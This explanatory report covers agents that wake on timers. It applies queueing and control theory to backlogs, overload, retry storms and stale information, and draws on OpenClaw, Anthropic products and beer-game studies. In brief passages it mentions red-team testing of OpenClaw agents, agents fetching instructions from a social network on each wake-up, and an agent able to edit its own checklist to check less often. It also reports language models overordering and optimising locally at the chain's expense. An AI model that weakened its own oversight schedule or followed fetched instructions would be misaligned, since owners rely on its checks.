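# Safety of AI agents that wake on a schedule and act on accumulated events

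## What is a heartbeat-scheduled agent, and what happens when it wakes?

A heartbeat-scheduled agent is a program built on a large language model that a timer wakes, usually every half hour to every few hours, without a message from its user. When it wakes, it reads what has arrived since last time (emails, calendar changes, notes from colleagues), acts on whatever seems to need a response, and stops until the timer fires again. The open-source assistant OpenClaw became the best-known example in early 2026, and by that autumn Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had personal agents that start work unprompted.

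The schedule affects safety in two ways. Between wake-ups, events go unhandled and whatever the agent last read goes out of date. When the agent wakes, it acts, often through its owner's real accounts, while the owner may well be asleep or in a meeting. How serious either problem is depends on mundane implementation details: how long the interval is, what text the model sees when it wakes, and where its reply goes.

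### Why an agent needs something to wake it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that gives it tools, such as sending an email, running a command or reading a calendar. When the model's output contains a tool request, the software carries it out, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop continues until the output contains no tool request. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents. It uses "AI agent" for a system of this kind, which plans and acts towards a goal over several rounds.

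Once the loop ends, no part of the model is running, so it cannot detect a new email. In a chat product, the user restarts the loop by typing. An agent that should work while its user is away needs another trigger. Cloudflare, which hosts such agents, lists the usual ones in its documentation, *Long-running agents*: a web request, a new connection, a call from another program, an inbound email, or an alarm set in advance. Cloudflare says an agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently". Its stored files and schedules remain while it is inactive, but anything held only in working memory is lost.

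Designers let the agent sleep mostly to save money. An agent with its own server incurs the full cost of that server even if it is dormant 99% of the time. Cloudflare calculates that on a platform that lets agents sleep, 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time amount to about 100 running at any moment. Each wake-up also adds expense because it normally requires at least one model call, even when there is nothing to do. This pushes designers towards longer intervals between wake-ups.

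A *run* is one stretch of an agent's work, from waking to going back to sleep. A *session* is the running transcript of messages and tool calls that the model sees while it works. The *wake interval*, or T, is the time between one scheduled wake-up and the next, and the *backlog* is the set of events waiting to be handled when the agent wakes. A wake-up is *event-triggered* when an event, such as an incoming message, starts the run instead of the schedule. A model's *context window* is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. When a session fills the window, the software replaces older parts of the session with a summary, which is called *compaction*.

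### Two meanings of "heartbeat"

In older computing usage, a heartbeat is a signal a machine sends to show that it is still running. Cloudflare still uses the word this way. Its platform shuts down an idle agent after roughly 70 to 140 seconds, and a developer can switch on a "heartbeat" that keeps resetting the countdown while the agent does slow work. In newer usage, including OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat is the timer that wakes the agent.

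If a machine sends out regular signs of life, silence indicates a failure. An agent on a wake-up timer, by contrast, usually stays quiet when it has nothing to report. Because a healthy agent is therefore silent most of the time, its silence doesn't show whether it has stopped working. Shapira and colleagues ran into a similar problem when an automated email check used by one of their agents, Ash, stopped running. The stoppage came to light only after a researcher complained about emails that had gone astray. According to Ash's reading of its log, the check had last run more than ten hours earlier.

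### One OpenClaw heartbeat, step by step

OpenClaw is a program that people install on their own machines to connect a language model of their choice to chat apps, files, tools and a scheduler. According to its April 2026 documentation, the default heartbeat interval was 30 minutes, or an hour for users who connect to Anthropic's models by account login or token.

When the timer comes due, the software first runs some checks without calling the model. If the owner has set active hours, say 9:00 to 22:00, it skips any wake-up outside them. If the agent is busy, it skips the wake-up and retries later. It also looks for a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which holds the owner's checklist. If the file contains only blank lines and headings, the software cancels the run to save the cost of a call. But if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

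OpenClaw's sample checklist has three lines. The agent should scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in with its owner during the day if nothing else is pending, and note what a stalled task lacks so it can ask "Peter" later. Owners can also set a separate interval for each task, such as every 30 minutes for the inbox and every two hours for the calendar. The model then receives only the tasks that are due.

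The software then sends the model a fixed prompt, in the form of an ordinary user message. It contains instructions to read the checklist if it exists, "follow it strictly", not "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. By default, the software adds the prompt to the agent's main session, the transcript that also holds the owner's conversation. This is called a *shared session*. An *isolated session* starts each run with a blank transcript instead, which OpenClaw estimates cuts the text per wake-up from about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read) to between 2,000 and 5,000.

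The fixed prompt does not contain the new emails, so the model has to call tools to read them, and an inbox it fails to open stays unread. What else it can do in a run depends on its permissions. Shapira and colleagues mention replying to an email, running a script and messaging the owner. Their agents had unrestricted command-line access and could rewrite their own instruction files, so an agent could in principle do a great deal in a single wake-up.

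The run ends with a reply. HEARTBEAT_OK is the *no-action reply*, and the software hides it from the user. If the code stands at the start or end of a reply with no more than 300 characters of other text, the software discards the whole reply, including any short remark the agent added. Any other reply counts as an alert. In April, however, the default destination for alerts was "none", so the run still took place, including any tool calls, but OpenClaw sent no message to any outside chat app. The chat history also hid the heartbeat prompts and the bare no-action replies, although the underlying transcript could keep them. An owner who kept OpenClaw's default settings could have an agent that woke 48 times a day without any message about it reaching their phone.

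Shapira and colleagues found that both heartbeats and *cron jobs* (tasks set for particular times) were buggy in practice. Scheduled tasks often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February fixed part of the problem. The researchers' agents also made little use of these mechanisms. An agent with a long project could have written itself a to-do list in HEARTBEAT.md and worked through it over successive wake-ups, but they never saw this happen without explicit instructions, even after the upgrade. Much of the behavior that looked autonomous happened because a person had noticed a failure or told the bot to check its email. Those agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may well behave differently.

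### How the heartbeat became an ordinary job

OpenClaw has since rebuilt the mechanism. By July 2026, its *Heartbeat* documentation described a dedicated tool that let the model specify whether to notify the owner, so the decision no longer depended on a code word in its text. The documentation also gave heartbeat runs a default time limit of the wake interval or ten minutes, whichever was shorter.

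By late November, OpenClaw no longer had a separate heartbeat feature. Its *Heartbeat migration* describes an upgrade tool that turns each old heartbeat into an ordinary automation job with its own schedule, prompt, delivery settings and run history. A new installation gets one such job, "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation and waits until the agent is idle. The interval and the shared session carry over from the old heartbeat. Reports now go to the owner by direct message by default. The no-action reply is now NO_REPLY, and the agent can record an outcome in the job's history without sending anything. Private notes attached to the job replace the checklist file. When a background task finishes, the follow-up starts automatically, without relying on a recurring timer.

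The migration also removed some safeguards. OpenClaw warns that migrated jobs may deliver the same update repeatedly because duplicates are no longer suppressed, and that a job with no working delivery route now runs, whereas the old heartbeat would have skipped it.

### Anthropic's five parts

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents*, published on 13 November 2026, is a general guide for companies that want to build such systems. Anthropic notes that an "always-on" agent actually spends most of its time asleep. It attributes the recent surge of interest in these agents to better judgement in the newest models and to falling prices. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, for example, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

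The guide lists five parts around the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Each source of events writes to the inbox, a durable list that is usually a database table, and a separate worker picks events off it. If the sources called the agent directly, two events that arrived together could start two competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The inbox also tracks the status of every event and can filter out duplicates.

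For a scheduled agent, this list holds the backlog. An event in a tracked inbox stays marked as unhandled if the model overlooks it. An OpenClaw heartbeat has no such list between the mailbox and the model, so the scheduler has no record that an overlooked email is outstanding.

Timers produce events, as do messages from other services and finished background jobs. Memory carries information from one run to the next, which matters most when each run starts a blank session. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stored as files, with access permissions and audit logs. The agent's permissions determine what it may do without asking, and the outbox delivers its work to the user.

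### Products that run on schedules

Developers could use a hosted scheduling service before the guide appeared. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced "scheduled deployments", which start a new session each time the schedule fires. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) dates the public beta to 9 June. Two other Anthropic products from 2026 are for individual users. According to the consultancy HatchWorks, Claude Cowork runs saved tasks hourly, daily or weekly, and Claude Code Routines start on a schedule, on a call from another service, or on an event in the code-hosting site GitHub.

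Anthropic announced Claude Duet for consumers as a research preview on 21 October, after Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok Bot and OpenAI's Dots had entered the field (吕, *Anthropic推出个人智能体*, 2026). *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (Dimache, 2026) lists Google's Gemini Spark, Amazon Quick and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot among the other agents that companies launched or substantially updated during the year.

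Muse wakes to check email and documents about every 30 minutes, and Duet only every few hours, according to DoNews' *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*. Anthropic says it chose the longer interval because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. It also acknowledges, as 吕 notes, that Duet may miss new items between its background checks. Duet reads and drafts on its own, but it shows the owner what it plans to do before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything.

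### An office agent, and the choices behind it

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to a shared mailbox, a calendar and a task list. Events arrive at an average rate of 12 an hour and the agent wakes every 30 minutes, so it finds six events on average, though the number may range from two to eleven. At 10:04 an employee emails the agent, asking it to send a client the new price list. At 10:21 the same employee writes that the list contains a mistake. The agent wakes at 10:30 and finds both messages. If the first email had woken it, the agent would probably have sent the wrong list by 10:05. But if a client had written at 10:02 to cancel a 10:25 meeting, the agent would have read the message too late.

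Designers can let either the clock or an event start a run, and many systems offer both. In the April version of OpenClaw, a user or another program could queue an event and either wake the agent at once or leave the event for the next heartbeat. It might make sense for urgent messages to wake the office agent and for the rest to wait for the timer, provided somebody can say in advance what counts as urgent.

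Agents also differ in which session they wake in. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the documentation for an agent called Hermes, describes a heartbeat that fires inside the current conversation, with everything said there in view, and a cron job that starts a fresh session each time. It recommends the heartbeat when the recurring task needs the conversation's context. The drawback of the heartbeat is that whatever the agent reads while unattended enters the transcript that the owner later relies on.

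If the office computer is off from 10:10 to 12:10, the agent misses four wake-ups. On restart, the software could perform all four runs in a row or replace them with one, which engineers call *coalescing*. Hermes coalesces them, and it handles any waiting message from the user first. This avoids three pointless runs, but the agent then has about 26 events to process in a single run instead of the usual six.

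Systems differ in who can change the schedule. In OpenClaw's April version, the checklist was a file that the agent could edit on request, or on its own initiative if the owner's prompt allowed it. That file could also hold the intervals for individual checks, so an agent with permission to edit the checklist could make itself check the inbox less often. In the current version, an agent can still update a job's notes during a run, but those notes no longer set any schedule. Anthropic lets customers pause, resume or archive a scheduled deployment, or trigger extra runs.

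The *review interval* is the time between human inspections of the agent's work, and it need not be related to T. If the office agent runs around the clock, events keep arriving at the same rate, and its owner checks its work once a day, then 48 runs and about 288 events occur between inspections.

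## How long do events wait, and how large does the backlog grow?

If each event takes the office agent one minute of work, an event waits 18 minutes on average before the agent starts on it. For 15 of those minutes the agent is asleep, and for the other three it is busy with earlier events. These figures were calculated using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and not measured on a running agent. They depend on how often events arrive, how much work each one takes, and the wake interval T.

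### The average wait

The basic result is Little's law, named after John Little. In the long run, the average number of waiting events (L) equals the arrival rate (λ) times the average wait (W):

L = λW

The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of work, as long as the backlog doesn't keep growing. For the office agent, 0.2 events a minute times 18 minutes gives 3.6 events waiting on average. The agent finds more when it wakes, six on average, because the backlog peaks then. An owner can also use the law to work out the wait from the backlog. If the inbox holds 12 unhandled events on average and 12 arrive per hour, the average wait is an hour.

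To derive the wait itself, assume that events arrive at random at a steady average rate, that the timer fires exactly every T minutes, and that the agent handles events in order of arrival. An event is equally likely to arrive at any point between two wake-ups, so it waits T/2 on average for the next one. The events that arrived earlier in the same interval are ahead of it. There are λT/2 of these on average, and if each takes b minutes, they add λbT/2 minutes. The product λb is the load, written ρ, which is the share of the agent's time that the work takes up. The average wait is therefore

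W = (T/2)(1 + ρ)

With T = 30, λ = 0.2 and b = 1, the load is 0.2 and the wait is 15 × 1.2 = 18 minutes. Other intervals give these results:

| Wake interval | Events at wake-up | Length of run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1 hour | 12 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 3 hours | 36 | 36 minutes | 108 minutes |

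At such a light load, a faster model hardly helps. Halving the work per event cuts 1.5 minutes from the 18-minute average, whereas halving the interval cuts nine. The average also doesn't show missed deadlines. If a message needs a response within ten minutes, the agent will still be asleep at the deadline two times out of three, however capable the model is.

The formula assumes that each run ends before the next wake-up is due, which becomes less realistic as the load rises. *The Gated-Service M/GI/1 Queue with Single Vacations* (Takine, 2026) gives a more general result for a server that pauses after each batch. If an agent sleeps 24 minutes after every run and a full cycle averages 30 minutes, the wait is 18.1 minutes. The small difference comes from chance clusters of arrivals and grows steeply with load. If each event took 4.5 minutes, making the load 0.9, clustering alone would add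 about 20 minutes to the wait.

Designers affect the load by setting how long the model may reason. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) models a server whose time per query depends on the number of reasoning tokens allowed. The queue is stable only while the load stays below 1. An agent that reasons at length about every email may make better decisions, but later emails wait longer.

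### Events that arrive during a run

Queueing theorists say a server that sleeps takes "vacations". Under *gated* service, the server handles only what was waiting when it returned, and anything that arrives during the run waits for the next run. *Sleep Mode Analysis via Workload Decomposition* (2011) defines *exhaustive* service as service that continues until the queue is empty.

The 18-minute figure is for gated service, which is how an agent behaves if it lists its inbox once at the start of a run. An agent instructed to check again before it stops comes close to exhaustive service, and the average wait falls to about 12 minutes. *A Two-Queue Polling Model with Two Priority Levels in the First Queue* (2014) explains that the wait under exhaustive service is the sum of the ordinary queue's wait, which is only seconds here, and the time left until the server returns. The office agent sleeps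 for about 24 minutes of every 30, so the time left averages about 12 minutes.

The drawback is that runs can become very long. According to the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), a server that starts with one customer stays busy for 1/(μ − λ) on average, where μ is the rate at which it can serve customers. For the office agent, each event waiting at the start of a run therefore adds an average of 1.25 minutes. At a load of 0.9, each adds 45 minutes, so a run that began with six events would last four and a half hours on average.

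### Waking by the clock or by the count

Heyman's *The T-Policy for the M/G/1 Queue* (1977) deals with a server that cannot watch its queue continuously. Under the T-policy, the server returns T minutes after it last finished work. Nous Research's Hermes agent is similar, because its heartbeat fires once the interval has elapsed and the session is idle. The N-policy instead activates the server as soon as N customers are waiting. Heyman showed that the best T-policy costs more than the best N-policy, and that under the best T-policy, the average number of customers waiting when the server returns equals the best N.

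Both policies balance the cost of starting the server against the cost of keeping customers waiting. For the office agent on a fixed timer, let K be the cost of a run before it handles any events, and h the cost of keeping one event waiting for an hour. With T in hours and λ in events per hour, the cost per hour is

K/T + hλ(T/2)(1 + ρ)

A longer interval shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal:

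T* = √(2K / (hλ(1 + ρ)))

Because of the square root, a run that costs four times as much justifies an interval only twice as long.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. At that price, a shared-session run costs $0.80 and an isolated run costs $0.04, based on OpenClaw's estimates of 100,000 and 5,000 tokens. If an hour's delay to one event costs the agent's owner $1, the best interval is 20 minutes for the shared session and about 4.5 minutes for the isolated one. For an owner who pays $0.80 a run, the 30-minute default is best only if an hour's delay costs 44 cents, which is too high an estimate for a newsletter and far too low for a cancelled meeting.

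Caching makes frequent runs cheaper. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text cached from a recent call, which cuts the cost of the 100,000-token run to $0.02 and the best interval to about three minutes. Kharisma (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, lists five-minute and one-hour caches for the previous version. If the five-minute cache works the same way for the new version, waking every three minutes costs about $0.40 an hour, while waking every 20 minutes costs $2.40 because the cache expires between runs. Both figures exclude the cost of the new text each run adds.

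That new text can account for most of the tokens an agent uses. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) simulated an agent waiting for a single job to finish. When the agent checked every 15 minutes for 24 hours and kept its whole history, it used 152,025 tokens on average. It used 11,881 if it saw only the current status at each check, and 212 if a plain script watched the job and called the agent once at the end. The pilot used one small model on a trivial task, so the exact ratios may not carry over. But in any shared session, each check adds text that the agent has to reread at later checks, at least until compaction.

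An agent that waits for one event a day should let the event wake it. The choice is less obvious at 12 events an hour, since waking for each one means 288 runs a day instead of 48. *Optimal Idle and Inspection Periods for M/G/1 Queues* (Kim and Serfozo, 1986) gives a formula for the best number of events to wait for. If an hour's delay again costs $1, the office agent should wait for four events when a run costs $0.80, but wake for every event when a run costs $0.04. At $0.80 a run, waiting for four events costs about $3.40 an hour in runs and delays, compared with $3.90 for the best timer.

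Kim and Serfozo also include a charge for watching the queue. If watching is free, the server should watch all the time. As the charge rises, the best N falls to 1 and the policy becomes essentially a plain timer. A small script can watch a mailbox for almost nothing, so there is little cost reason to wake a large model just to check for mail.

An agent that wakes only after a set number of events can leave an urgent message waiting when events are rare, a weakness that doesn't show up in average costs. If the agent waits for four events and one arrives each hour, an urgent message could wait three hours. A sensible design would add a maximum wait.

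### After an outage

Suppose the office computer is off for eight hours and 96 events are waiting when it restarts. The agent can handle 60 an hour, but 12 more arrive each hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 48 an hour. Clearing it takes 96/48 = 2 hours, during which the agent handles 120 events, including the new arrivals. In general, the clearing time is the backlog divided by the difference between the service rate and the arrival rate, so it rises sharply as the two rates get closer. If each event took four minutes instead of one, the agent could handle only 15 an hour and would need 32 hours to catch up.

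In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this kind of recovery on a real language-model server. They overloaded it for 107 seconds, which left a backlog of about 182 seconds of work. New requests then took up 60% of the server's capacity, so Zhang and Wang calculated that the backlog would take about 455 seconds to clear. When clients did not retry, service returned to normal 480 to 540 seconds after the overload.

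A time limit on runs can slow recovery much more. Under OpenClaw's ten-minute default, the office agent would handle ten events per wake-up while six new ones arrived between wake-ups. Recovery would take about 11 hours, even if the agent kept all the work it finished before each interruption.

Active hours amount to a planned outage every night. With a window from 9:00 to 22:00, the last wake-up is at 21:30 and the next is at 9:00. If events arrived at the same rate all night, 138 of them would be waiting each morning, and the average wait for a wake-up would rise from 15 minutes to nearly three hours. Most offices get less mail at night, so the real effect would be smaller.

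Unreliable timers like those in the study by Shapira and colleagues have a milder version of the same effect. If one wake-up in five fails at random, an event's average wait for a successful wake-up rises from 15 to 22.5 minutes, because an event is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

### How overload can sustain itself

The outage calculation assumes that the backlog creates no work of its own. When it does, the system may not recover at all.

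Mogul and Ramakrishnan's *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* (1996) describes an early example from operating systems. Some computers interrupt whatever they are doing for each arriving network packet. If packets arrive fast enough, the machine spends all its time on interrupts and delivers no packets, a condition called receive livelock. MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions for Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* explains the remedy, which is to turn interrupts off under heavy load and poll for packets instead.

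An event-triggered wake-up works like an interrupt, and a heartbeat is a form of polling. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to start a run and load the session, and another minute to handle each event. An agent that wakes for every event can then handle at most 40 events an hour, while one that wakes every half hour and works through a batch can handle 59. The risk of falling behind is greater if new events cut short the current run. On Hunt and colleagues' board, a notification that arrives during an agent's turn ends the turn once its running tool calls finish, so a rapid stream of notifications could in principle keep an agent restarting. OpenClaw enforces at least 30 seconds between event-triggered heartbeat runs and holds back further ones after five starts within a minute.

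A *metastable failure* is a breakdown that continues after its original cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced a framework for such failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), and Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched for them in public incident reports from many organizations in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. The standard example is a retry storm. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a server whose queues stay full and whose useful work stays near zero long after the initial overload has ended.

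Zhang and Wang reproduced this on their language-model server. Clients gave up on a request after 120 seconds and sent it again, up to four attempts in total. New requests needed 0.6 of the server's capacity, but with four attempts each they needed 2.4 times its capacity. After the same 107-second overload, the server delivered answers to none of the requests that arrived over the next 12 minutes. Cancelling abandoned requests raised the share answered to at most 38%, because the retries that the server started had typically queued for so long that the client gave up again less than half a second later.

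Amazon's cloud business had a similar problem in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a database outage of nearly three hours ended at 2:25 a.m. A system that manages physical servers then had to renew its connections, or leases, with a huge number of them. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The system was in "congestive collapse", and engineers had to throttle incoming work and restart machines to clear the queues. The leases were restored at 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered.

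A brief surge of agent sessions can also keep a server overloaded long after the surge ends, even without retries. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, replayed recorded agent sessions on a server that normally used a twelfth of its capacity for reading prompts. After they doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes, the rate of satisfactorily completed sessions over the next hour was about 88% lower than without the surge. Slow responses kept sessions open for longer, so by Little's law more were open at once. Their combined text no longer fitted in the cache, so the server had to reread it, which slowed every session further. In a related test with a burst of short sessions, ending the leftover sessions restored service within two minutes.

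### When an agent could cause its own overload

Retries are dangerous once the load times the number of attempts exceeds 1. The office agent has a load of 0.2, so four attempts per event would raise it to 0.8, and the agent would be slow but stable. If the load started at 0.3, four attempts would raise it to 1.2, which is too high.

Time limits can have the same effect as retries. Suppose a ten-minute limit stops a run that has saved no record of its progress. The next run starts over, with six more events to handle. Any backlog of more than ten events would then never clear. Random variation alone would produce a backlog that large about twice a day, so the agent would probably get stuck even without an outage. The agent can avoid this by marking each event as handled as soon as it finishes that event.

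Follow-up messages add to the arrival rate. If each handled event leads to m new ones on average, the rate rises from λ to λ/(1 − m). When half of the office agent's messages get a reply that needs handling, 12 events an hour become 24. At m = 0.8 the rate reaches 60 an hour, which is the most the agent can handle. At m = 1 or more, the chain of messages keeps going however fast the agent works.

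This could happen when agents write to each other. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how OpenClaw agents joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by adding it to their heartbeat checklists. Every 30 minutes, an agent fetched instructions from the site, checked the feed, and perhaps commented or posted. Many agents can read the same post, so it can attract several replies. The heartbeat limits how often each agent takes part, which slows the growth in messages but doesn't prevent it.

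A delay can add events to the backlog because people send reminders. If 48 of the senders have written again by the time the office computer restarts, the backlog grows to 144 and takes three hours to clear instead of two. An agent that reads each email thread as a whole could avoid most of this extra work, since a reminder rarely adds anything new.

When many agents share a model provider, the timing of other agents' requests can disrupt even a well-behaved agent. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes agents that all retry at the same fixed interval after a provider error and so keep hitting the provider's rate limit together. It recommends increasing the delay after each failure and adding a random amount to it. *HiveMind* (2026) instead coordinates the retries of all agents that use the same account key. Agents that all wake on the hour and half hour could cause similar bursts of requests even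 when nothing has failed, and adding random offsets to their wake times would probably help too.

### Where agents depart from the formulas

The waiting-time formula treats events as independent, but real events are often related. A supplier's failure may prompt twenty emails in five minutes. At the same average rate, such clusters produce larger backlogs and longer waits behind other events than random arrivals do. Sometimes one event cancels the work another would have needed, as the 10:21 correction to the price list does. The formula still counts two minutes of work in that case, and it leaves out the harm from acting on the first message alone.

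The work per event also changes with the size of the batch. An agent that handles six emails in one run loads the session only once, so each email takes less work than it would alone. But if the agent has to check whether any events conflict, it has 15 pairs to compare for six events and 4,560 for 96. A large enough backlog may not fit into the context window. Takine extends the theory to service times that depend on batch size, but a designer would have to measure how an agent's working time grows with its backlog before using that result.

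The way an agent works through a batch also affects when each event is finished. In the office example, an agent that handles events one by one finishes each an average of about 19 minutes after it arrives. If it reads and thinks about the whole batch before acting, the average rises to about 22 minutes, even though the total work is the same. The extra three minutes may be worthwhile if reading everything first lets the agent notice the 10:21 correction before it sends the price list.

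Finally, the formulas assume that an event leaves the queue only when the server has dealt with it. A language model may read an email and wrongly classify it as needing no action. If the software then marks the email as handled, the recorded wait looks normal even though the sender is still waiting for an answer.

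## What goes wrong when an agent acts on old information?

An agent's decision at one wake-up stays in force until the next. If the office agent sets the heating at 10:00 and the sun comes out at 10:05, the heating runs at the old setting until 10:30. This usually does little harm, but it can cause problems when the agent's own actions change what it is checking. The agent can then overcorrect in one direction and then the other, causing the swings it was supposed to remove.

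### How old the information gets

Engineers measure this with the *age of information*, the time since the source produced the newest update the receiver has. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits the measure to a 2012 paper by Kaul, Yates and Gruteser. If the office agent reads a live thermometer whenever it wakes, the age of its reading is zero at each wake and climbs to T just before the next. The average age is T/2, or 15 minutes. If the thermometer's reading is already ten minutes old when the agent reads it, the average is 25 minutes.

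Age differs from the waiting time of an event because it grows even when nothing has happened. Old information is only wrong if the world has changed since. If a fact changes at random at an average rate μ, and each change makes the agent's copy wrong until the next wake-up, the copy is wrong for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − e^(−μT)) / (μT)

If a meeting-room calendar changes every two hours on average, an agent that wakes every 30 minutes has an outdated copy about 12% of the time, and one that wakes every four hours has an outdated copy 57% of the time. Either interval would be fine for a supplier's postal address, which rarely changes.

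*ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from stored copies of changing data, also found that exposure to stale data depended on the product of the refresh interval and the rate at which the data changed. How long ago the system first built its store made no difference, because scheduled refreshes kept replacing the contents.

### Why late corrections overshoot

Suppose the office is 5 degrees too cold. At each wake-up, the agent reads the thermometer and sets the heating to change the temperature by K times the error per hour. With K = 0.6, that is 3 degrees an hour, and the heating keeps going at that rate until the agent wakes again. If nothing else affects the temperature, the agent removes a fraction KT of the error in each interval:

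next error = (1 − KT) × current error

An agent that wakes every 30 minutes has KT = 0.3, so 70% of the previous error remains at each wake-up. The room goes from 5 degrees too cold to 3.5 and then 2.45. With a four-hour interval, KT is 2.4 and the multiplier is −1.4. The room warms by 12 degrees and ends up 7 degrees too hot. The agent then cools it at 4.2 degrees an hour for four hours, which leaves it 9.8 degrees too cold. Each interval reverses the error and makes it 40% larger, even though the thermometer is accurate and the agent chooses the right direction each time it wakes.

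When KT is below 1, the room approaches the target without overshooting, and at exactly 1 it gets there in a single interval. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots, but by less each time. Above 2, the error grows. With K = 0.6, the room overshoots once the interval exceeds 1 hour 40 minutes, and the error grows once it exceeds 3 hours 20 minutes. Because only the product of K and T matters, an agent that sleeps for four hours can still be stable if it corrects gently. For example, with K = 0.2 its multiplier is 0.2.

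Delay harms any feedback loop because the controller keeps correcting after the error has gone. Engineers often approximate the effect of holding a decision as an added delay of T/2, the average age of the reading behind it. This works well when KT is small, but near the stability limit it makes the loop seem more stable than it is. A controller that acts continuously on a reading τ hours old becomes unstable when Kτ reaches π/2. Substituting T/2 for τ gives a limit of KT = π, or about 5 hours 14 minutes for this heating, but the true limit is 3 hours 20 minutes.

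Any further delay makes things worse. Suppose the agent relies on notes from its previous run instead of the live thermometer, so that it always responds to the error of one interval ago:

next error = current error − KT × previous error

The limit is now KT = 1 instead of 2. (The solutions are powers of the roots of z² − z + KT = 0. Once KT exceeds 1/4, both roots have size √(KT), so the error grows when KT is above 1.) With a two-hour interval, KT is 1.2. An agent that reads the thermometer takes the room from 5 degrees too cold to 1 degree too hot and then to 0.2 too cold. If it uses the old notes, and the room has been 5 degrees too cold for a while, the room goes to 1 degree too hot, then 7 and 5.8 too hot, then 2.6 and 9.6 too cold.

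Several agents can also destabilize a system that each could manage alone. If they wake together and correct the same error without knowing about each other, their values of K add up. Four agents that wake every hour with K = 0.6 behave exactly like one that wakes every four hours. One-off actions add up too. If two agents each notice that the office is ten chairs short and each order ten, the office ends up with ten too many.

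### People who forget what they have ordered

Even an agent with up-to-date information can overcorrect if its actions take time to take effect. The standard demonstration is the beer game, which *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) used as an experiment. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain, which takes at least three weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5 and eight cases a week from then on.

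In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, demand changed only once, but stocks swung between shortage and surplus with an average period of 21 weeks. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. The teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule of this kind to each of the 44 players:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

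Here α is the fraction of the gap the player tries to close each week, much like KT in the heating example, and β is the share of goods already on order that the player takes into account. The average β was 0.34. Sterman compares a player with β = 0 to a diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

At one factory, the player closed 65% of the gap each week and ignored everything on order. Its orders rose to 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69. At another, the player closed 35% of the gap and counted everything on order, and the factory's orders swung less than its customer's. In simulations, the cheapest rule closed the whole gap every week and counted all the goods on order. An agent that keeps track of its own pending actions can therefore make large corrections despite a delay.

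Most players didn't realise that they had caused the swings. When asked to sketch customer demand, most drew a wave. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that orders became more variable up the supply chain even when every player knew the distribution of demand.

A scheduled agent could make this mistake very quickly. Suppose the office needs ten boxes of paper, delivery takes two days, and the agent checks the shelf every half hour. If it looks only at the shelf, it could order ten boxes 96 times before the first delivery. If it counts a fraction β of the boxes on order and keeps ordering to close the remaining gap, the total levels off at 10/β, which is 29 boxes for Sterman's average player. Waking more often doesn't help, because it only gives the agent more chances to reorder. Re-reading the shelf just before each order doesn't help either, because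 the shelf doesn't show which boxes are already on their way. An isolated session adds to the risk because it starts with a blank transcript, so the agent can't see its earlier orders unless notes or a tool supply them.

### Language models in the beer game

Several groups of researchers have since had language models play the game. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with 32 repetitions of each set-up. They report that order variance increased by 74% to 82%, and that the models gave too little weight to goods on order in every condition. When one stronger model played among weaker ones, in any position above the retailer, its own company's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. Sharing information about stocks and backlogs along the chain reduced the swings in orders.

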